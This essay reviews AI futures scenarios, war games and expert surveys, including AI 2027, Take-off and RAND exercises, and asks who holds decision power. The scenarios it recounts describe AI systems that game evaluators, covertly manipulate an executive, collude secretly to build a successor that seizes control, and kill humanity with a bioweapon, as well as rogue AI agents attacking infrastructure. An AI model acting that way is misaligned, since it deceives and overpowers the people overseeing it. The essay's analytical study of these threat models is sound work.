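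If it blockades the island, a nuclear standoff follows and the American president makes concessions. Auditors from other countries then take up posts at data centres and chip factories, using cameras, satellite images and hardware tracking. They can't rule out hidden sites, but they provide far more verification than existed a month before the crisis. The second ending suggests that verification had been absent partly because both governments had been willing to permit so little, although Washington had treated its absence as a fact. It also suggests that the two governments could have built some verification earlier without a nuclear threat.

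### Who decides in Take-off

Take-off splits into branches in early 2030, by which time people run companies mostly by approving what AI systems recommend. Their last good opportunities to change course came in late 2027. A small team at FrontierAI suspected that the company's models behaved well only because they had learned what evaluators wanted. Executives dismissed the concern, and researchers who raised it received poor reviews or waited longer for security clearance. EthosAI unsuccessfully urged the government to slow development. The branches differ in whether the team was right, which FrontierAI could have found out more than two years earlier.

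The American president makes one apparently important decision in between. Worried about how much power FrontierAI has gathered, he asks its chief executive to release the company's best internal system, Pantheon, to the public. The chief executive resists until Pantheon persuades him. He could have refused, so his agreement passes the usual test for a choice. But Pantheon supplied the reasons and could by then tailor an argument to the person hearing it, so his formal approval is little evidence of who made the decision.

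The AI systems' goals determine which of the two endings people get. If the systems are benevolent, people end up rich and uneasy, and in 2032 they agree to slow down and consider what kind of future they want. They can do this because the systems permit and organise it. In the other ending, AI systems with conflicting goals bargain secretly for months and agree to build a joint successor. The successor takes over, but people keep a comfortable protected area about as large as North America because of some of the older systems' sympathy for humanity.

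### Other sets and the people they rely on

Other sets of policy scenarios make different assumptions about who can act. RAND's 2025 scenarios on AGI and the rise and fall of nations focus on states and on how centralised AGI development becomes, which governments can influence. The OECD's trajectories to 2030 range from a stall in AI progress to an acceleration. They describe conditions that officials may have to prepare for, rather than options to choose from.

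Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two AI Pathways for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. They chose directions that people often mention but rarely describe in detail, interviewed specialists, and worked out what each would require. In the Tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems with little independence and obtain many of the benefits people expect from AGI. In the d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) pathway, many communities and organisations develop technologies that make society harder to attack or dominate.

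The Tool AI scenario depends on the few developers who could build autonomous systems choosing not to, or on someone being able to stop them. Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred this kind of future, at least in the near term. A reader of the announcement contrasted this with a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which only one of 39 people voted for banning AI agents. A project member replied that the interviewees mostly saw Tool AI as a temporary stage that would let people develop AGI later, when they were better prepared, and that a permanent ban might have received a different response.

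Someone would still have to enforce a temporary restriction while autonomous systems become easier to build. The pathway shows what people could gain by holding back, but the interviewed experts' preference for it is weak evidence that companies would hold back.

The d/acc pathway spreads decisions much more widely, and its difficulties are more ordinary. The same reader pointed out that batteries are still too expensive to store several days of electricity, and that growing food under artificial light is inefficient. Thousands of towns may be free to become more self-sufficient but unable to afford it. Foresight arranged for forecasters on the website Metaculus to predict milestones from both pathways. Their forecasts may show whether such obstacles are shrinking, but not whether anyone should want these futures.

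### AI 2027 and its committee

The best-known dated narrative is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025. It predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote a scenario in 2021 that, according to *AI 2027*, foresaw models that reason step by step, $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. Export controls are a government decision, so his record covers some politics as well as technology.

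In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By mid-2027, two generations of these agents, Agent-2 and Agent-3, have automated most of this work, and progress is ten times as fast as it would be without AI. The agents help create Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher with goals its makers did not intend. A race with China makes every delay look dangerous.

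The tenfold speed explains much of what the story implies about human agency. A year of ordinary research now takes about five weeks. If officials deliberated for a month while the agents kept working, research would advance by ten months at the old pace, and during the year it might take to pass a law, it would advance by a decade.

In AI 2027, a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials has to decide in October 2027 whether to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is misaligned. The committee votes six to four to continue in one version of the scenario, and eight to two to slow down and investigate in the other. Two people changing sides would have reversed the first result. Congress, voters and everyone outside the United States have no vote.

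TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) outlines both endings. After the vote to continue, the AI directs the rapid construction of robot factories, which the story compares to American bomber production in the Second World War. Once it has enough robots to manage without people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. After the vote to slow down, the government pools computing resources and brings outside researchers into OpenBrain. The company returns to designs that leave a readable record of the AI's reasoning, so people can catch misalignment as it develops.

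Readable reasoning is important in both this story and the Centre's Diplomacy scenario. In Unstable Pause, developers give it up for better performance and nobody with authority stops them, while in *AI 2027* a committee restores it. A company or regulator could make the design decision to preserve it well before an emergency, although it helps only if the written reasoning reflects what the system is doing.

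The public does not regain control in the better ending, because the superintelligence is loyal to the oversight committee. The people who vote in October 2027 therefore also gain by far the most power. In terms of Borretti's tree, the eight members who vote to slow down avoid Classic Doom and arrive at something like the World State, with a committee in place of a single operator.

Some readers who admire the scenario consider only the first ending realistic, because the slowdown requires too much luck. The committee can choose to investigate, but it doesn't control whether the investigation finds the problem or whether researchers can fix it before a rival catches up. A reader who thinks alignment will take many years would expect disaster whichever way the committee votes, and would want the decision to come before anyone builds Agent-4. In July 2026 the group itself moved towards longer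 delays, with a plan for a verified slowdown by America and China (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

### What grading can test

Because *AI 2027* gives dates and figures, people can check it against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted. If everything continued at that rate, the committee would meet about 46 months after publication, in early 2029, instead of 30 months after, in October 2027.

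An outside assessment from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had put progress only about a month behind the scenario. That is not very different from a pace of 65 percent, though it sounds far more favourable. After six months, a one-month delay means a pace of 83 percent, while a pace of 65 percent means a delay of about two months. Small disagreements over which events to count can produce a gap of that size, so early grades are a poor guide to whether the scenario is running slightly late or years late.

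The overall figure also combines measures that behaved differently. One is uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI researchers' work. The AI Futures Project says its uplift estimate for early 2025 was too high, partly because the research organisation METR had not yet published a study in which AI slowed programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025 is now about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

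A commenter at the newsletter Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders, explained that uplift scored only 17 percent mostly because of this corrected starting point. Suppose forecasters think AI makes researchers 20 percent faster and expect 50 percent a year later, but the true figures turn out to be zero and 20. Uplift rose by 20 of the expected 30 points, but compared with the old starting estimate it appears not to have risen at all. The commenter also said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario and had moved further ahead since the grading. A later grade could therefore be higher without any change in how useful AI is for research.

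Uplift matters most to the story because the whole sequence from Agent-2 to Agent-4 depends on AI accelerating its own development, yet it is among the hardest items to measure. Revenue is easy to measure, but a company can earn a lot from customer service and programming tools without getting much closer to an automated researcher.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected AI to match humans before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than others did. But two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when such AI will arrive, because one of them thinks the tests are a weaker guide to real work. Epoch gives this as a major difference between Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and the AI company Mechanize. Their disagreement would remain even if scores rose as both expected.

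None of this tests the fork. A perfect grade for 2025 and 2026 would show that the authors understood the pace of AI development, but not whether a committee would hold the decisive vote, whether Agent-4 would have the goals the story gives it, or whether slowing down would help. Readers may trust the unchecked parts because the checked ones were right, and vivid detail makes that easier.

### The dispute over the timeline model

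The main published criticism of the modelling behind *AI 2027* came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal. One of the models extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete in about half of attempts. The model gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

Such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The date hardly depends on what AI can do today. A system that starts with a horizon of one minute reaches infinity in the same 50 months as one that starts with an hour, if its first doubling also takes five months. For titotal, this meant that an assumption about the shape of the curve was producing results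 that readers would attribute to data.

Lifland, replying for the group, accepted several of the errors titotal had found but still defended faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that could do every task people can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would have to become infinite at some point. This is a reasonable argument for the general shape, but it doesn't justify making each doubling 10 percent shorter than the last. At 5 percent, the same sum gives 100 months instead of 50. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new timelines model, which it called a significant improvement.

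The date in *AI 2027* was more tentative than the title suggests, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". A later date would matter for human agency even if the rest of the story were right. Each additional year before research becomes automated gives legislatures another session to decide who sits on the committee, or whether a committee should have this power at all. The criticism shows that the model was weaker evidence against having those extra years than it appeared, though it does not show that any of them will be available.

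### How much follows from the form

The Centre's set spreads decisions among companies, regulators, presidents and voters over several years, while *AI 2027* gives the most important one to about ten people within weeks. Some of this contrast comes from how the scenarios are written. A story with a single fork must have one decisive moment and someone to make the choice. A month-by-month account also shows individuals, while a policy set that covers a year in a few paragraphs will attribute the same events to "Europe" or "the government", terms that may stand for a few ministers.

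The scenarios also differ in purpose. The Centre wrote for policymakers and looked for futures in which their decisions mattered. It also gave European institutions prominent roles, such as enforcing a truce between America and China in Multipolar World. *AI 2027* is a prediction, so there was no similar reason to include a role for every reader.

But the form cannot explain everything, because the Centre's own scenarios vary in the same way. Plateau and Take-off have the same authors, layout and intended readers. In Plateau, regulators, open-source programmers and business customers are still making consequential decisions in 2028. In Take-off, the leaders of two companies and two governments have made most of the consequential decisions by then, and two years later people are approving recommendations from machines. The main difference between the scenarios is the speed of AI research.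 Anyone who expects research to accelerate tenfold will probably write a story in which a few people decide, whatever the format.

The form has more influence over where the story branches. *AI 2027* begins in 2025 and does not branch until October 2027, so it shows no alternative course for the two years in which other people could have acted. Yet a law passed in 2026 could have required much of what saves humanity in the slowdown ending, such as outside researchers inside the company and AI that reasons in readable text. Placing the branch a year earlier would give that decision to the 535 members of Congress without changing how fast the AI improves.

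## Role-play exercises and experiments on scenario thinking

In a written scenario, the writer decides what every character does, but in a role-play exercise, different people play the president, the rival government and the head of the laboratory. Any of them can do something the designer did not expect, such as refusing an offer or breaking a promise. These exercises give some evidence about what people try to do when they have power over AI, although the players know that their choices have no real consequences.

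### Intelligence Rising

The longest-running of these games is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of exercises at Oxford and Cambridge. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes early versions, tried at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 players. The game had few rules at first. Players chose their own parts, such as a diplomat, a robotics company or a campaign group, and could attempt anything they had time for. A game lasted four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In each turn the players negotiated and then acted, partly in secret, and the facilitator announced the results, sometimes after drawing a random number to help decide them. To keep the game realistic without making players too cautious, the designers suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought the real actor had only a 10 percent chance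 of doing.

In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 unemployment had reached 17.1 percent, but a basic income and other services kept most people content. Someone had developed AGI, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 percent. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. The facilitator decided how technology progressed and what effects the players' actions had, so this ending reflects the facilitator's view of AI as well as the players' decisions.

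Later versions have more structure. Most have four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues explain in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025) that all teams commit to their actions before learning what the others have chosen. Each team gets only two policy actions per turn, so a government that uses both on a treaty cannot also regulate its own companies that turn. Teams also divide their researchers among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which technologies must come before others. The game tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), and the designers have not managed to make a much shorter version work.

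Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. A specialist in eliciting expert judgement questioned the three senior facilitators, who recalled that races between teams were destabilising and that companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments. They also recalled that international agreements and threats to them came up repeatedly, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

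Players in these games evidently treated the race as something they could stop, since they kept negotiating agreements to get out of it. They had trouble making those agreements hold. Agreements are also the weak point in the theoretical race model, because each team gains by secretly cutting back on safety.

Facilitators' recollections are a reasonable source for patterns like these but a poor one for the share of games that ended well. Even an exact count would depend heavily on the facilitators' assumptions. Suppose that somebody builds a superintelligence in each of 40 games, and the facilitator rolls a die to decide whether it is safe. About seven games end well if only a six counts as safe, and about 20 do if a four, five or six counts, even though the players behaved the same way.

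### The AI Futures Project's exercise

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the players' decisions matter alongside those of AI systems with their own goals. The game can represent these goals only coarsely, because no list could cover the millions of goals an AI might have.

In one game, a developer kept its best model from the public for a time. That AI ran on nearly half of the world's computing power and was far ahead of all the others. In another phase of the game, the public had access to the most advanced systems. This access made little difference to the outcome, though it might have mattered more if there had been a pause. China acted less boldly than it could have, and might have done better by pushing for a deal early.

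Another game began from a much more hopeful position. The American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the real one seemed likely to be, and it led an international agreement to pause. A good ending from that start would not show how likely such a government is.

Two games are far too few to show how often players reach a good ending. Where the exercises and *AI 2027* agree, they are not two separate pieces of evidence, because the exercises fed into the story and the same group's views about how fast AI improves probably shape both.

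### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's format is older and much shorter. RAND had used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation before adapting them for attacks on information systems. For RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an invented conflict between Iran and the United States in an exercise that RAND ran six times in five months. According to its website, RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has now run "hundreds" of simulations about advanced AI.

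*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the American president's senior national security advisers, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through systems worldwide.

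The four groups had 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth group had worked in government, but only one of the 12 in the third had.

Every group spent the first turn trying to work out whether China or an AI acting alone was behind the attack, because the best responses to the two were incompatible. Players thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and in that case they wanted to prevent any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had acted alone, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. They found some measures worth taking in either case, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

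In the second turn, all four groups wanted to strike back at the AI agents and cooperate with other countries, but they did not know how to do either fast enough. They also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines selectively, but doubted that the government could. Players in some of the most powerful US offices could make decisions but had few ways to carry them out. They asked for a channel to Beijing, backup systems and shutdown plans, all of which someone would have had to prepare before the crisis.

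Players in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) had more room to choose a direction. The exercise was run six times. Players first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached it already and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. They all had the same briefing, so much of the difference came from their beliefs about AGI, especially about whether the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage.

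*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 players, the largest of the three published sets. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help in a natural outbreak.

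Each of these exercises ends when players recommend a course of action to the president, before anyone finds out whether it would have worked, so there are no good or bad endings to count. Smith and colleagues plan to run the robot scenario again with changes, such as giving players a quick way to identify the attacker. If similar groups then chose differently, the comparison would be better evidence of that capability's value than players' requests for it.

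### How closely players resemble real decision-makers

Playing a conflict out seems to predict decisions better than thinking about it. Avin and colleagues cite research in which both experts and novices forecast badly when told to imagine themselves in another person's position, but much better when groups took on the roles and interacted. In *Role thinking* (2011), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong gave figures for nine real conflicts. Guessing would have picked the actual decision 28 percent of the time. Novices who imagined each side's position were right 33 percent of the time and experts 31 percent, while groups of novices who played the conflicts out were right 60 percent of the time.

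These were disputes between people, with a few possible decisions. A game about advanced AI also has to settle technical questions that negotiation can't answer, such as whether an alignment method works. Role-play may therefore be a fair guide to whether two governments would reach a deal, but a poor one to whether the deal would save them.

A game's results also depend on who plays. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of methods, makes the same point about official expert consultations. RAND invited officials from agencies that deal with AI, then others who had shown an interest in it, so its groups probably took the technology more seriously than a typical cabinet would. Roles also change judgement. Avin and colleagues mention an experiment in which people with identical data made different forecasts depending on the role they were playing. If someone playing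 a general predicts a Chinese attack, the prediction may reflect how generals think or only how people imagine they do.

It is hard to know how the lack of real stakes affects players' choices. They may take risks that would frighten an actual president, but they can also make concessions without facing voters or shareholders afterwards. A game that lasts a few hours also leaves out most of what slows governments down, such as lawsuits and staff who disagree.

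The rules also affect the findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that their game deals with conditions resembling a race between four or more powerful actors, and that one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Because the game pushed players to compete, the agreements they reached are more informative than the fact that they raced.

The games also give nearly every player power. Avin and colleagues wanted players to face hard decisions "from a position of power", and Avin writes in a survey that "We are not mere bystanders in this technological revolution." Players with that power will naturally find that choices matter. Few are asked to play someone with little power, such as a clerk whose job disappears during the game. RAND's Rich Girven describes the Day After exercises as a source of structured feedback for a field that is still largely speculative. That is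 fair, but the feedback comes from other people's reactions, not from AI systems.

### How imagining a future changes judgement

Psychologists have found that merely imagining an event can make people think it more probable, so players who leave a game more worried about AI have not necessarily learned that it is dangerous.

John Carroll (1978) showed in *The effect of imagining an event on expectations for the event* that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter better chances than those who imagined a Ford victory. A second experiment, about a college football team's coming season, had a similar result. Participants received no new information in either experiment. Carroll attributed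 the effect to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

His participants imagined the event only briefly. A player who has spent five hours as the head of an AI company, or a reader who has followed a month-by-month account that ends in human extinction, will find that future much easier to picture. The effect also applies to hopeful futures, so a detailed story about a successful treaty could make treaties look more achievable than they are.

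Considering many futures can lead people to overestimate how likely each one is. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists considered futures for countries such as Canada, where the question was whether Quebec would leave. When he divided broad possibilities into specific stories about how each might come about, the experts gave the stories probabilities that added up to more than one, which is impossible for futures that exclude each other. Foxes, his term for experts who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better, were more prone to this error than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were good at seeing how each story could happen, so they found too many of them likely.

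An invented example shows how much this can distort a forecast. Someone gives a country a 30 percent chance of breaking up and a 70 percent chance of staying together. She then reads four stories about a break-up and gives each a 15 percent chance, and four about staying together and gives each 25 percent. Her figures add up to 160 percent. If she scales them down to 100, the chance of a break-up comes out at 37.5 percent, a quarter higher than her first estimate, although she has learned nothing about the country from the stories.

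The same thing could easily happen to a reader of AI scenarios. A set with six kinds of catastrophe and two kinds of success gives catastrophe more chances to seem plausible. Readers can take a simple precaution to help guard against this: write down their overall estimate before reading, then check afterwards that their separate probabilities still add up to 100 percent. They can then see whether their estimate has changed and, if it has, whether any argument in the set justifies the change.

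Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) tested scenarios on people closer to real decisions in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*. Practitioners judged long-term investments before and after considering how those investments would fare in particular scenarios. Using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. They thought better of an investment if it did well in a scenario and worse of it if it did badly. After working with several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments.

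That preference is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep choices open during the transition. But the experiments measured only experts' opinions of investments, not how the investments turned out. They also suggest that the futures in a set need to differ on whatever the reader is trying to judge. The two endings of *AI 2027*, for example, depend on how a committee votes, but the same rapid AI progress precedes both. Because readers see only one pace of progress, nothing in the story counteracts the impression that fast progress is likely.

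### The arithmetic of detailed stories

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent (0.8^10). A reader who finds every step convincing may still find the whole scenario convincing.

The steps in an AI scenario are rarely independent. Faster research, for example, makes both an early AGI and a panicked government more likely. These links can greatly change the chance of the whole scenario, even if each step still has an 80 percent chance.

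| How the ten steps are related | Chance that all ten happen |
|---|---|
| Independent | 11% |
| They share a cause that makes all of them more likely | 45% |
| They always happen together | 80% |
| They can never all happen | 0% |

The second row assumes a 75 percent chance that AI research speeds up sharply. Each step has a 95 percent chance of happening if it does and a 35 percent chance if it doesn't. Each step's overall chance is still 80 percent, but the ten steps now tend to succeed or fail together, so the whole story is about four times as likely as it would be with independent steps.

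If each step has an 80 percent chance *given that all the earlier ones have happened*, the chance that they all happen is 11 percent regardless of any connections between the steps, because the figures already account for them. Critics who multiply probabilities to dismiss a scenario often don't make clear whether their figures are conditional in this way. They may be treating steps as independent when the first few would make the rest almost certain.

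A story's low probability is also no reason to dismiss its ending. If five mutually exclusive stories each had an 11 percent chance and all ended in a takeover, a takeover would be more likely than not. *AI 2027* could be wrong about the committee, the month and the company, and humanity could still lose control by another route.

### Choices that look decisive, and choices that disappear

A story with one dramatic branch encourages readers to credit that choice with everything that follows. In such a story, a committee vote like the one in *AI 2027* raises the chance of safety from zero to 100 percent. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that after a vote to stop, investigators have a 60 percent chance of finding the fault, researchers have a 50 percent chance of repairing it, and the company has a 60 percent chance of staying ahead of its rivals in the meantime. Each figure assumes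 that the earlier steps succeeded. A vote to stop then leads to safety only 18 percent of the time. If the AI had a 10 percent chance of being harmless anyway, the vote raised the chance of safety by eight percentage points.

An earlier law on outside researchers and readable reasoning might raise the chance of finding the fault to 90 percent and the chance of repairing it to 70 percent. A vote to stop would then lead to safety 38 percent of the time and be worth 28 points. The legislators who passed that law would have contributed most of the difference, but they would be only background in a story that opens on the day of the vote.

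Scenarios obscure human choices most when they have no decision point before the crisis. In Robot Insurgency, the agents are already loose when play begins. People built them and decided how closely to monitor them and what they could reach, but no player takes those people's roles. Smith and colleagues start there because they expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises. In some runs of their exercises, they also ask players to work backwards and consider what could have prevented the events. Without that step, officials might conclude that human agency begins with the emergency response.

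Readers can do the same with any linear story by asking at each step who could have made it less likely. In the ten-step story with an 11 percent chance, halving the chance of any one step halves the chance of the whole story, to about 5 percent, provided the other steps are still as likely once that step has happened. An official who delays a permit in step two can therefore make as much difference as a president in step ten. The delay no longer makes this difference if another company can get the permit instead.

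## Surveys and forecasts of how much control people will keep

Role-play exercises show what a few dozen people do with imaginary power. Researchers can survey thousands of people about how much control they expect humanity to keep, and repeat the survey later to see whether opinion has changed. The answers depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded.

### Everyday decisions in 2035

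*The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports a survey that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University ran in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They asked technologists, executives, academics and activists whether, by 2035, the design of smart machines, bots and AI systems would let people "easily be in control" of most of the decisions affecting them that they make with the help of technology. Of the 540 who responded, 56 percent said no and 44 percent said yes.

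Many of those who said no thought the companies and governments running these systems gain little by giving users more control. Others thought the systems are too complicated for users to direct, or that people prefer convenience and rarely use the controls they already have. Paul Jones, an information scientist, pointed out that people hardly ever override a search engine's default settings, though they can. Those who said yes expected laws and social norms to catch up with AI, as they believed had happened with earlier technologies. They also expected companies to protect human agency because customers would demand it. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about what customers want, and habits like the one Jones described support the pessimists' view.

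The question was about how technology would be designed, which leaves open what people will do with it. One respondent, who published an answer online as *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), noted that the question could be about whether technology that lets people stay in control is possible, whether some of it will exist, or whether most technology will be like that. The respondent expected it to exist but was not sure people would use it. Another respondent, J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University, thought the real issue would be which humans are in control.

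*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports a later Elon University survey on how well people will cope with AI. Elon invited more than 4,000 experts, and 386 replied between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 82 percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years. Fifty-six percent thought that when AI does play that larger role, it will "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. That phrase covers both a map that suggests a route and a program that refuses a loan, so the figure can't show how many experts expect people to lose control.

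In their written answers, the experts worried most about the loss of human agency. They split almost evenly on whether people would be satisfied with AI: 33 percent expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 31 percent the reverse, and 33 percent equal amounts. Many wrote that most people would passively accept AI's influence. About a quarter of the 197 essay writers who described how they had worked said they had used a language model for at least part of their answer.

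Neither canvassing used a random sample, so the percentages describe only the people who replied. The two 56 percent figures match by coincidence, because the questions were different.

Polls of the American public also find widespread concern. In an Elon poll of 1,005 adults, reported in The Center Square's *Elon poll*, more than half expected AI to do more harm than good over the next decade to several human capacities, including people's sense of individual agency. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63 percent thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control and 53 percent thought it was likely to destroy humanity, so at least a tenth thought a loss of control likely but not destruction.

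### What experts expect

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions, and scores them as the results come in. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the forecasts. The experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 percent. The median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories.

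If the experts are right, the share of working hours that involve AI will grow to several times the 0.5 to 3.5 percent that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for 2024, but most work in 2030 will still be done without it. That would give institutions more time to adapt than the heads of AI laboratories expect, though AI companies could still automate their own research without noticeably changing that share nationally.

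AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about extreme outcomes since 2016. It published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio reports that they gave, on average, an 18.3 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the average was higher because some researchers gave very high figures. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

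AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023 to take its survey, and about a tenth replied. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. Respondents worried more about people misusing AI than about AI with goals of its own. Around 70 percent considered authoritarian control of populations a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

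The main question combines extinction and disempowerment into a single outcome, so the answers don't show how many researchers expect people to survive without power. A researcher who expects a comfortable life under a benevolent AI also has to decide whether that counts as severe disempowerment. FRI avoided this problem in spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, by asking about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. But that question excludes futures in which everyone survives without any say in what happens.

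### How wording changes the answers

In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers saw a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they saw a 50 percent chance by 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the two dates are 56 years apart, given that occupations are made of tasks. Sarma and colleagues cite an even larger gap in the 2023 survey, between 2047 and 2116. They add that asking about the same definition in different ways can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. An official using the latest survey to estimate how long governments have to prepare could reasonably conclude that they have either 16 years or 72.

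Answers to questions about risk depend less on wording, but the differences still matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that between 41 and 51 percent of them, depending on the version of the question, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10 percent. Only 38 percent gave "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 10 percent chance. Portfolio reports that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, just 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question, though someone can consider a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about other things.

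A small change in wording can also change what a survey question measures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey at Harvard University that adapted the AI Impacts question and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers in 2023. With the added word, respondents have to imagine that nobody gets in AI's way, which removes most of the human response from the estimate. The difference of 34 points does not reliably measure the value of that response, because the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. Isolating the effect of the word would require giving both versions to similar people at the same time.

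### Forecasting the five worlds

Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) asks forecasters to divide 100 percent among the five futures that Aaronson and Barak described. By October 2025, 245 forecasters had collectively given 29.9 percent to Futurama, 26.3 percent to AI-Dystopia and 18.3 percent to Singularia, which left about 25 percent for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together. A few months earlier, 230 forecasters had collectively given 11.8 percent to AI-Fizzle and 16.5 percent to Paperclipalypse.

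In the earlier figures, the three worlds where civilisation continues in recognisable form add up to almost 64 percent. That total includes AI-Dystopia, where a tiny elite has control, so it is not the chance that most people keep control.

The question closes at the end of 2049, so forecasters have little reason to answer it carefully. Metaculus awards points for accuracy, but nobody will lose any for a careless answer until 2050. Betting with real money would not help much. Suppose a trader can pay 30 cents for a share that will be worth a dollar if Futurama happens, and she believes the chance is 40 percent. She expects to gain a third, but over 23 years that is only about 1.3 percent a year, less than she could earn from many safe investments. Traders would have even less reason to buy shares in Paperclipalypse, because they would not be alive to collect if it happened.

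Two similar questions on Manifold, a prediction market, suggest that such long-range prices are only loosely tied to any common estimate. Paperclipalypse is at 7 percent in *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and 30 percent in *Which AI future will we get?* If traders were seriously trading for profit, they would buy in the first market and sell in the second until the prices were close. Both markets run until 2150. The creator of the second calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market and plans to use its probabilities as a guide when deciding the result, so traders there are partly betting on what other traders will believe.

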